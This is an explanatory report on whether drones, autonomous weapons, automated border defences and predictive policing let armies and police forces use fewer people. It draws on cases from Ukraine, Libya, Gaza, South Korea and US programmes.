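Some of the most direct evidence of drones choosing their own targets comes from wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and of those used in several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener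 Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software, with readable object-recognition code.

The code alone would not prove that the software chose the target, because a drone can use similar software to follow a target that its pilot has picked. Investigators would also need evidence that nobody was controlling the drone or approving its target. The drone did not hit the petrol station that the software may have chosen.

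Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. But autonomous guidance can also mean navigating to fixed coordinates without satellite navigation, so software may not have chosen the targets in the Kyiv strike. Russia has also been sending jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective than at night. Analysts suspect it is using these flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

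Because buildings such as power stations do not move, a drone can hit them without software that chooses targets. Shaheds generally follow routes that people assign before launch, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). Kasapoğlu reports that Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, or about 260 a day, and most of them probably had no remote pilot. To hit moving targets, Russia has steered some long-range drones by live video over Starlink, though Zagorodnyuk says Ukraine managed to restrict this in February 2026.

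### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Some commentators have suggested that the first killing by an autonomous weapon took place in Libya in 2020. They point to the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter designed for use against people, which can loiter before it attacks. That spring the UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, was driving Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous systems and mentioned that other loitering munitions took part too. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

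The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and the government side also had Bayraktar TB2s, larger armed drones with human pilots. The passage does not identify any victim of a Kargu-2 or describe a particular attack by one. The Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* points out that the UN report does not establish which mode the operators used. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, likewise writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone while operating without human supervision.

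Turkey's denials do not settle the question either. The head of STM, which makes the drone, denied that it attacks autonomously and said that an operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times. Pressing a button could mean approving a target, or only launching a drone that then finds and attacks targets by itself. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official said that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both men had reason to protect Turkey's reputation, and STM had said that the drone uses machine learning to select and engage targets and that 20 of them can work together, The Independent reports.

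The Kargu-2 did not replace the government's soldiers, even if one did attack people without human control. The panel called the new technology a significant force multiplier for ground units. Howitzers, rocket launchers and Turkish advisers also supported those units.

### How many drones can one person control?

The largest coordinated group of drones that Ukrainian units have reportedly used in combat seems to be eight. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and tests had reached 25. A human decides whether to strike, while the software divides the work among the drones and adjusts if one fails.

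The officer said that a standard mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. For three drones, the crew falls from three people per drone to one, a clear case of substitution within the crew. Swarmer's founder has claimed far wider use, in more than 70,000 operations, according to Defense One (2025). That number may well include tasks simpler than coordinated attacks.

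Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five of them to one pilot. A target can be 35 to 60 km away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Software flies the route, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If each strike takes five minutes, flying five bombers by hand would take at least 275 minutes of pilots' time, and the software reduces that to 25 minutes.

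Ukrainian cargo drones now work in a similar way. An operator in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for a group of drones. He switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month. Doubling deliveries also meant packing twice as many loads, and the ministry does not give the number of drones or people, so we can't tell how much labor each delivery took.

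Small groups of coordinated drones are clearly in use, and analysts differ mainly over whether to call them swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds no swarming on a meaningful scale in Ukraine and uses the term "single operator, multi-platform" instead. Militarnyi sees real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's software but considers current deployments small and tactical.

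Larger numbers of drones per operator come from tests. RUSI says that one person can control 100 drones with today's technology. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration in Maryland in which an operator marked five points on a tank and pressed a button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves. The drones carried chalk instead of explosive, and the tank belonged to the head of the company that makes the software.

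Ground robots are harder to automate because front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked. DevDroid's machine-gun robot reportedly held a position for 45 days, but the company's robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link before their operators take over again.

Drones that need less human control cost more. The head of Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomy modules, estimates that a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone that can lock on to a target. The swarm drone would have to replace three to five of the cheaper drones to save money. His company argues that it could replace up to ten in difficult missions. An army that is short of pilots might buy it even if it saved no money.

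Automation means fewer pilots are needed, but it does not reduce the rest of the crew. Even automating the launch might not help much with that. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade, told the outlet Oboronka that automated launch from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

Five ordinary FPV teams of four have 20 people. If one pilot could fly for all five teams, the army would save four people, or 20%. If one navigator could also serve all five, it would save eight in total. The remaining 12 would be the pilot, the navigator and ten people who handle explosives, repair drones, drive or maintain the radio link. If the software let the teams fly more missions, those ten would have more drones to prepare.

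## Have programs to field drones in mass reduced the number of soldiers?

Programs to field drones in mass have not yet reduced the number of soldiers. The United States has raised its plans from thousands of expendable drones to hundreds of thousands, but it also plans to have more troops. One Ukrainian army corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line infantry by the end of 2026, but Ukraine is so short of infantry that it would still need more even if the plan succeeded completely. South Korea's forces have shrunk considerably, but mainly because the country has fewer young men.

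### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field several thousand uncrewed systems within two years, all cheap enough that the military could accept losing many of them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials intended the new systems to supplement expensive ships and aircraft, not to replace them, so Replicator was not a plan to employ fewer people. In January 2026 the research service still listed the number of people needed to operate thousands of such machines as an open question for Congress.

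The program cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks and Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that they had to find much of the first year's money in other accounts because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late. Congress never passed a regular budget for 2025. The first systems reached troops in spring 2024, and Hicks says the program was on track when she left office in January 2025.

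Replicator probably missed its deadline. A former official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the program, said troops had received hundreds of systems by June 2025 and thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified, but a Washington Times review cited by DroneXL (2026) concluded that the military had fielded only hundreds by the August deadline. Late budgets may explain part of the shortfall. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) also blames the lack of a permanent home and steady funding.

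In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Defense One calls this the end of Replicator, but Hicks and Sherman think its core has survived under another name. They quote the commander of US forces in the Pacific, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was alive.

### From thousands to hundreds of thousands

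Replicator's successors are meant to field many more drones. In December 2025 the US Army announced that the Drone Dominance program would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Replicator also had $1 billion. If it had bought 3,000 systems, they would have cost more than $300,000 each on average, though some were boats and larger loitering munitions, and part of the money went on software.

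By September 2026, the Pentagon's stated goal was more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Ukraine used about that many each month in 2025. The Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 drones after a first competition between manufacturers and planned to buy 60,000 more after a second. The drones had improved quickly between the two. Only 24% flew 10 km in the first competition, while all 11 models tested at long range in the second reached 15 km.

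The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks it down:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack
- $4.5 billion for systems that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

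Less than a third of the money would buy drones or other unmanned systems. All of it depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through such a bill. It isn't clear how much the two sums overlap.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that DAWG's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That comparison greatly overstates the growth in drone spending, because the new request includes work that other offices used to pay for. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026), so the real increase is closer to fourfold.

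The Pentagon is also creating an organisation to use the drones. In spring 2026 Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare within an existing command. It does not exist yet, although Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* treats the announcement as its establishment. On 30 September Hegseth announced a more ambitious version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. He hopes to establish it on 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each military department is also introducing job specialties so that people can make a career of operating autonomous systems.

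### Planned troop numbers in the United States

Congress sets the size of the active-duty force each year. The table adds up the figures for each service from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) and shows the totals beside the drone budgets. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Authorised active-duty troops | Money for drones |
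|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,316,944 | Replicator announced near the end of the year |
| 2024 | 1,284,500 | About $0.5 billion for Replicator |
| 2025 | 1,276,700 | About $0.5 billion for Replicator |
| 2026 | 1,302,800 | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems |
| 2027 | 1,342,900 (requested) | $54.0 billion requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The rows for 2024 and 2025 leave out other drone programs, so the table exaggerates the jump in spending. The troop numbers are comparable from year to year. They fell by about 40,000 while Replicator was getting started, then rose by 66,200, or 5%, as the drone programs grew. The House of Representatives has passed the 2027 figure, and a Senate committee has approved it.

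Replicator cannot explain the fall in troop numbers, because it had delivered very little by then. The military could not find enough recruits. The Army, Navy and Air Force all missed their 2023 recruiting goals, according to Task & Purpose's *The US military wants to add 44,500 additional troops next year*. A Senate committee recommended lower troop limits for 2024 because it thought unreachable targets would encourage the services to put quantity before quality. Recruiting recovered in 2024, and planned troop numbers rose again.

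Drones seem to account for some of the posts the Army and Air Force want to add. The Army wants 15,000 more active-duty soldiers, mostly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and countering drones. The Air Force wants 8,900 more people, particularly maintainers and security forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Budget Calls for More Airmen, More Guardians in 2027*. Maintainers already made up more than half of the people needed to keep a Reaper drone in the air.

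Over a longer period the change is small. Congress authorised 1.38 million active-duty troops for 2001, before the Air Force built up its fleet of armed drones, and the 2027 request is only 3% lower. The authorised number rose to 1.43 million for 2011, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and fell as those wars wound down. Wars and recruiting explain these changes much better than drones do.

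Ferguson worried that Western governments were cutting troop numbers because they expected machines to replace soldiers. He noted that the American force had shrunk to 1.28 million by 2024 and was still shrinking. He also cited Nick Carter, who said in 2020, when he was head of the British armed forces, that robots could make up a quarter of Britain's troops within a decade. The American force has since started growing again.

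### Ukraine's plan to replace a third of its infantry

A Ukrainian plan to replace about a third of infantry with machines in 2026 seems to cover only one formation, the Third Army Corps. In April several news outlets reported it as a plan for Ukraine as a whole, among them SWN in *Ukraine sends machines instead of soldiers to the battlefield* (2026), which cites CNN. NV's *Ukraine pushes robots into combat to cut losses on war’s deadliest sectors* reports that Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps' armed-robot company, told Politico that robots would replace up to 30% of personnel on the hardest parts of the front. Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it* reports that in May an adviser to Andrii Biletskyi, the corps' commander, said the goal was to replace roughly 30% of the corps' own infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026.

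Military Times (2026) reports that the defence ministry instead planned to field 25,000 ground robots and wanted robots to do all front-line logistics. An army could do both without withdrawing any riflemen from forward posts.

Biletskyi has put the corps' target more carefully. According to the Lowy Institute, he argues that units that use ground robots well could need up to 30% less front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% less later. A lower need for infantry would not necessarily reduce the number serving, especially in an army that already has too few.

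In June Maksym Zhorin, the corps' deputy commander, expected to reach the 30% target by autumn, according to 24 Kanal. In September Biletskyi still described it as a plan for the end of the year, InternetUA reports. A battalion commander said in November that robots were handling about 80% of the corps' front-line logistics, according to EconoTimes. That figure measures supply work, not how many infantry the corps has replaced. The corps could also count trips that robots make in place of infantry towards its 30%, even if it kept just as many soldiers in forward posts.

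Ukraine seems to have about 100,000 trained infantry and to need about 200,000. If the plan worked perfectly across the whole army, robots would reduce the need by 30%, to 140,000, and Ukraine would still be 40,000 short. Nobody would go home, although exhausted soldiers might get more rest. The Third Army Corps has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its brigades are below full strength. The army also needs more people to operate and repair its drones and robots.

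### Why cheaper force may not mean fewer soldiers

Inventors have expected weapons to shrink armies before. Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked rapid-fire gun in 1862. He wrote in an 1877 letter that he had hoped it would let one man do the fighting of a hundred, so that armies would need far fewer men and fewer would die of wounds and disease. The armies of the First World War had much better machine guns, yet they mobilised more than 60 million men. Railways, conscription and growing populations made such large armies possible. Machine guns made each soldier deadlier, but every side had them, so no government could safely cut its army.

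The number of people an army needs is the amount of force it wants multiplied by the people it takes to produce each unit of force. If robots reduce the people needed per unit by 30%, an army can produce the same force with 30% fewer people, or keep everyone and produce about 43% more force (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If it wants more than that, it has to recruit. Similarly, the US Air Force flew its surveillance drones for so many more hours that it needed more drone pilots.

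An army is less likely to shrink when it faces a rival that also uses drones. If Russia uses the soldiers that drones free up to put more drones over the front, Ukraine cannot easily cut its own army. Defending against drones also takes people, which is why the US Army wants more of them for air defence and countering drones.

Governments sometimes choose a smaller army. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower cut troops and relied on a growing nuclear arsenal to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Ferguson considers this a warning, because nuclear weapons neither deterred small wars nor helped to win them, and by 1961 President John F. Kennedy wanted a more flexible strategy. Drones may replace soldiers better than nuclear weapons did, since armies can also use them in small wars.

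Rising troop numbers are therefore weak evidence that machines save no labor. They mostly reflect governments' choice to keep soldiers as well as machines while they can still find recruits. An AI with few human helpers would not have that choice, so how much machines can do for an army that cannot find people matters more for the labor barrier.

### Countries that are running out of recruits

South Korea's defence ministry reported in 2025 that the armed forces had shrunk by about 20% in six years, to 450,000, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript. The number of 20-year-old men had fallen by 30% over the same period, to about 230,000. A government can raise pay, lengthen service or recruit more women, but it cannot quickly increase the number of 20-year-olds. Ukraine has a similar problem because of emigration.

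In such countries, troop numbers can fall while the use of machines grows without one causing the other. South Korea's forces would have shrunk even without drones. The ministry also said it had about 50,000 fewer troops than it needed, so machines had not yet made up for the shortfall. South Korea now plans to use sensors and other machines on its border with the North so that fewer soldiers can keep watch.

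## Can sensors and remote guns guard a border?

Cameras and remote guns let a few soldiers watch a long border and stop small groups from crossing it, but in a large attack soldiers have to reach the breaches and fight. On 7 October 2023 thousands of people led by Hamas broke through Israel's automated barrier around Gaza, and organised reinforcements took hours to arrive. South Korea still plans to cut its front-line guards by almost three-quarters by 2040 and rely on AI surveillance instead.

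### The parts of an automated perimeter

A patrol walking along a fence watches for intruders, looks for holes, shoots if necessary and arrests people. An automated perimeter divides this work between machines and soldiers.

| Part | What it does | Effect on patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Slows intruders down | Depends on them, because intruders can cut an undefended fence |
| Underground sensors | Detect digging | Replace some searches for tunnels |
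| Cameras and radar | Spot people approaching | Replace most of a patrol's watching |
| Remote guns | Shoot at people near the fence | Replace a patrol's fire, but can't search or arrest anyone |
| Control room | Watches the screens and operates the guns | Moves sentries indoors |
| Reaction force | Drives to a breach, fights, makes arrests | Does what is left of the patrol's job |

Watching a screen around the clock takes as many people as manning a sentry post. A week has 168 hours, so if each soldier works 42 of them, either job needs four soldiers. Cameras save labor only if an observer can cover more of the fence than a sentry could. Suppose one observer watches the cameras on five towers that would otherwise each need a sentry. Four soldiers can then do the watching that would otherwise take 20, though the army also needs technicians to maintain the cameras. The reaction force is harder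 to shrink because its size depends on how many intruders might come at once.

### Who fires the guns

Israel developed its Sentry Tech towers because attacks on patrols along the Gaza fence killed some soldiers each year. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes them as unmanned armoured pillboxes about 15 feet tall, with cameras, a radar for foggy days and a machine gun. The operators, mostly women, sit in a central control room. When they detect an intruder, an operator opens the top of the tower and brings out the gun, according to StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008). The army's orders, not the machine, determine whether she needs a superior's permission to fire. The army introduced the system in 2008 and used it only around Gaza for years before planning to put it at West Bank checkpoints, Middle East Eye reports.

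A soldier still fired the towers' guns, but from a position away from the fence. Michigan Public (2016) described an observation room on the Nahal Oz base, beside the Gaza border, where soldiers watched live video 24 hours a day. They could see suspected militants on motorcycles, but not the tunnels underground.

It is less clear whether a person fires South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung developed for the border with North Korea. It can shoot an intruder up to 800 metres away who does not surrender. Lawfare, citing the head of the Samsung team among others, concludes that the robot can select and attack a target by itself while a human supervises and can switch it off. But Ynet's *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* lists South Korea among the countries that use remote-controlled guns. Both could be right, since an army can own a gun with an automatic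 mode and choose not to use that mode.

The choice of mode makes little difference to the number of people needed, because either mode requires someone to watch. Stilwell's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ* quotes a Samsung spokesman who argued that robots, unlike soldiers, do not fall asleep or lose concentration. That is a good reason to give a sentry a robot, but South Korea still had about 22,000 front-line guards in 2026, nearly two decades after Samsung's team leader described the gun.

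### The years when the barrier worked

Before October 2023 the Gaza barrier seemed to work. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the Israeli military concluded that the underground part had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to DW. Hamas apparently agreed. It used no tunnels to cross on October 7, according to Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*, although Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had spent part of the night before worrying about them. The underground wall and sensors had closed one route with few soldiers, so they did substitute for troops there.

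The quiet years are weaker evidence about the fence above ground. Hamas had been preparing plans to overwhelm the Israeli division at Gaza since 2016, and it postponed the attack more than once. An enemy saving his strength for one large attack will make few small ones, so having few crossings does not show that the barrier could have stopped him. Even so, the barrier probably made crossing harder. A few men with wire cutters stood little chance against cameras and machine guns, and Hamas instead organised an assault by thousands.

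### October 7

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a rocket barrage that drove soldiers into shelters. In the next half-hour, 1,175 attackers crossed the border, according to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. Israel had 767 soldiers stationed there, JTA (2025) reports. The attackers could choose where to concentrate, so soldiers at individual posts faced much worse odds than these totals suggest.

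The military's inquiries, published from February 2025, estimated that 5,000 to 5,500 people crossed during the day, including several thousand civilians who followed the fighters. Hamas has maintained that only hundreds of its own fighters took part (Al-Monitor, 2025). JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports 114 breaches in the fence, along with seven boats, six paragliders, 57 drones and 3,889 rockets.

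Drones disabled the army's observation systems, so operators lacked the video they needed to follow the attackers or aim a remote gun. According to Lappin, the air force had not developed a defence against low-altitude threats. The attackers also relied heavily on bulldozers and vehicles to breach the border. Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through* describes a bulldozer breaking through at a border gate near the kibbutz of Nirim at around 6:30.

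Some observers still saw the attackers coming, and those at the Erez crossing reported a convoy of pickup trucks at 6:32, three minutes after the attack began. A reserve platoon tried to outflank the convoy's fighters at 6:35, but its commanders ordered it back because there were too many attackers. By 6:42 the attackers were storming the crossing, according to Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*.

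The control rooms were vulnerable as well. The base at Nahal Oz, a few hundred yards from the fence, had 81 combat soldiers that morning, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Its other personnel included observers, medics and drivers. The attackers overran the base and took seven observers to Gaza at about 10:30, Israel National News reports. The remote guns had spared soldiers the dangerous patrols along the fence, but operators a few hundred yards away still need infantry to protect them.

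The alarm spread fairly quickly. The Gaza Division declared an infiltration emergency at 6:37, and the military's underground headquarters did so at 6:48. By 7:30 Israel had activated all its regular army forces, according to Israel Hayom (2025). But The Jewish Chronicle reports that the inquiry found reinforcements reached the scene only at about noon, five and a half hours after the attack began. Some officers arrived much earlier because they drove south without waiting for orders.

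Middle East Eye reports that by 7 a.m. fighters had killed the commander of the division's southern brigade and many company and platoon commanders. The Jerusalem Post also blames chaos at headquarters and commanders who would not admit that Hamas had beaten them. In the kibbutz of Be'eri, residents fought almost alone for seven hours, and some of the troops who did arrive waited outside for their commanders, according to The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*. The Gaza Division was out of action for nearly ten hours. In all, the attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

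Some of these details may change. Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that an expert panel reviewed the military's inquiries in November 2025, judged five of them inadequate and said the military would have to redo them.

### Fragile machines or missing soldiers?

One explanation for the collapse is that the technology was fragile. Drones can blind a whole control room by disabling its cameras, whereas an attacker facing a line of human sentries has to deal with each of them. Israel could fix some of this with spare cameras, better defences against drones and control rooms much further from the border. None of these would require many more people, so fragile equipment alone is not a strong argument against replacing people with machines.

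But the attack on Erez suggests that the army would still have been losing the battle even if every camera on the border had kept working. The observers there saw the attackers in time to report them, but the platoon that responded was too small.

The barrier was partly responsible for the shortage of soldiers. Confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops along the border, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army redirected resources to the West Bank and the north, World Israel News reports. Since at least some of the soldiers freed from Gaza went to other fronts, the barrier seems to have moved soldiers more than it reduced the number the army needed. Israel might have moved them anyway, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had told the military three months earlier to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

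The number of soldiers the border needed depended on what Hamas intended to do, which Israel badly misjudged. Its military assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The regional command's worst case was about 70 infiltrators at two places, for which 767 soldiers with cameras and remote guns would probably have been plenty. The actual number of infiltrators was more than 70 times higher.

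The army also had warnings. It obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. Halevi, the head of the military, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began. The inquiries counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. From about 9 p.m. the evening before, intelligence officers noticed preparations for rocket fire, men entering tunnels and dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active in Gaza. They did not tell the battalions guarding the border, because they wanted to protect their sources. Halevi later said the observers had kept reporting calmly until the last moment. Those who failed were mostly the observers' superiors, and additional sentries would have reported to the same people.

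The panel that reviewed the inquiries listed the military's false picture of Gaza and Hamas first among its six main causes. That seems to explain why Israel was unprepared. It also shows that the barrier's saving in labor depended on early warning. A government can guard a border with few soldiers if it learns of a large attack early enough to bring in others. If it can't count on a warning, it has to keep the others nearby all the time. Matching just the first wave one for one would have taken about 400 more soldiers on duty that morning, and perhaps three times as many in total to allow for rest and leave. With better analysis of the warnings, by people or software, the military could have brought those soldiers in only when they were needed.

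### South Korea's plan for 2040

In April 2026 South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that AI surveillance would let the army reduce its front-line guards from 22,000 to 6,000. He said lines of troops along the wire had become "physically impossible" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Ahn later said the cut would come in phases, with 2040 as the goal (TASS, *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*).

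The remaining guards would still be fairly closely spaced by the standards of Israel's border with Gaza, which is about 60 km long. South Korea's land border is about 250 km long.

| Border | Soldiers | Per km |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2026 | 22,000 | 88 |
| South Korea, planned for 2040 | 6,000 | 24 |
| Israel at Gaza, 7 October 2023 | 767 | 13 |

The South Korean numbers probably include guards who are resting or on leave, while the Israeli number counts the troops at the border on a holiday morning. If only a third of the 6,000 were on duty at once, South Korea would have eight per kilometre, fewer than Israel had.

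The saving would be 16,000 soldiers, about a third of the 50,000 that the ministry says its forces lack. Some of the plan's other measures would move work to other people, with private companies guarding more rear-area bases and the Coast Guard taking over coastal surveillance, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). The military also wants about 50,000 technical specialists to operate advanced weapons, and mobile units to respond when the sensors detect something. If those units are not counted in the 6,000, the border will need more people than that.

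The army has begun to reorganise, but so far it has mostly made plans. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that it intends to create the first dedicated border security groups, in two infantry divisions, on 1 October 2027. It will see how they perform before setting up larger brigades. Soldiers still work inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, where a North Korean mine injured three of them on 21 September 2026. The army's chief then proposed sending robots and drones on such missions. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the authorities are studying how to do so safely, because a robot might stray across the line into the North.

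A shortage of computing power may slow the plan. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI systems, and has around 500, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Security rules forbid it from renting the rest from commercial cloud companies. But the estimate seems to cover military AI in general, and software that spots people in border video might need only a small share of those chips.

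In *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* (Koo, 2026), the columnist Koo Bon-young objects to the cut because of what happened to Israel, and points out that North Korea's army is far stronger than Hamas. But 22,000 guards spread along a fence could not stop a full invasion by that army either. Their job is to catch small groups and raise the alarm, while the combat units behind them do most of the fighting. Those units currently take turns guarding the fence. Under the new system they would stay behind it and train, which could give South Korea the reaction force that Israel lacked, provided the troops can reach the fence in time. Koo wants the army to prepare their routes to the fence before it withdraws the guards.

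## Do cameras and prediction software replace police officers?

Police use cameras, crime forecasts and gunshot sensors to decide where to go, but officers still have to go there. Cameras that nobody watches have not measurably reduced crime, and crime forecasts seem to help little unless police visibly patrol the predicted locations. In Chicago, gunshot sensors gave officers so much extra work that they answered other emergency calls more slowly. These tools most clearly save police work when they prevent crimes, as cameras do in car parks.

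Policing offers better evidence than war about what machines add, because a police force can install cameras in some neighbourhoods first and compare crime there with crime elsewhere. In a few cities, researchers assigned the technology to districts at random. No army will defend one sector with drones and a similar one without them just to compare the results. Most of the policing studies measure crime rather than staffing, so the labor involved has to be inferred from the details of how police used each machine.

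### Cameras and the people who watch them

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, reviewed 40 years of research on video cameras. The 76 studies they covered compared areas that got cameras with areas that did not, before and after installation. On average the cameras reduced crime modestly. They worked best in car parks and also reduced crime in residential areas. Only 6 of the 50 studies that checked found that crime had moved to nearby areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that in an earlier review of 44 studies, crime fell by an average of 16% overall and 51% in car parks.

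Cameras reduced crime when someone monitored them live. Passive systems, which only record video for police to review later, had no measurable effect. Effective camera systems therefore need operators, about four for each screen watched around the clock, as in border surveillance.

Police in Newark, New Jersey, had operators watching their cameras, but the cameras had no significant effect on most measures of crime, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes. One problem was that each operator had too many cameras to watch closely. Another was that dispatchers ranked operators' reports by urgency along with all other reports, so police could arrive at a suspected drug deal after the people involved had left.

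Piza and three colleagues tested a remedy by randomly choosing some of the camera areas to receive an extra operator and two patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Over about 40 four-hour tours, violent crime and disorder fell significantly compared with the other areas, though the drug trade changed much less. The tours took three people and about 480 hours of work if each car carried one officer, or five people and about 800 hours if each carried two. Newark got better results from its cameras by adding people, but the trial can't separate the operator's contribution from that of the patrol cars because the police always used them together.

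### Forecasting where crime will happen

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to estimate where crimes are likely to happen next. Police analysts already do this by mapping hot spots, the places where crimes have recently concentrated. Software could save labor by replacing the analysts, or by directing patrols to places where each hour of patrolling prevents more crime.

In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers randomly assigned some police districts to use crime forecasts while others used ordinary hot spots. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Both groups paid officers overtime for their operations, according to RAND, which ran the evaluation. The forecasts changed where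 officers went but did not remove the need for officers.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the most favourable results. The software it tested adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the assumption that one burglary temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. CrimeSolutions reports that in Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software reduced burglary and car crime by 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol time (about two eight-hour shifts), compared with patrols that followed the analysts.

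If the result is right, a department could prevent the same number of crimes with somewhat fewer patrols, or keep its patrols and have less crime. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold predictive policing software. The institute also finds that the more rigorous trials have tended to produce more modest results.

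Researchers randomly divided 20 Philadelphia districts into four groups to test different uses of the forecasts. In the first, a marked police car patrolled the predicted areas. In the second, plain-clothes officers patrolled them in an unmarked car. In the third, officers only heard about the predicted areas at roll-call, and the fourth had no access to the software. Property crime was 31% lower than expected in the areas with marked cars, but this estimate is uncertain because few crimes happen in such small areas in three months. Neither unmarked cars nor roll-call briefings did better than ordinary policing, according to CrimeSolutions, and violent crime was higher in the districts that only had briefings.

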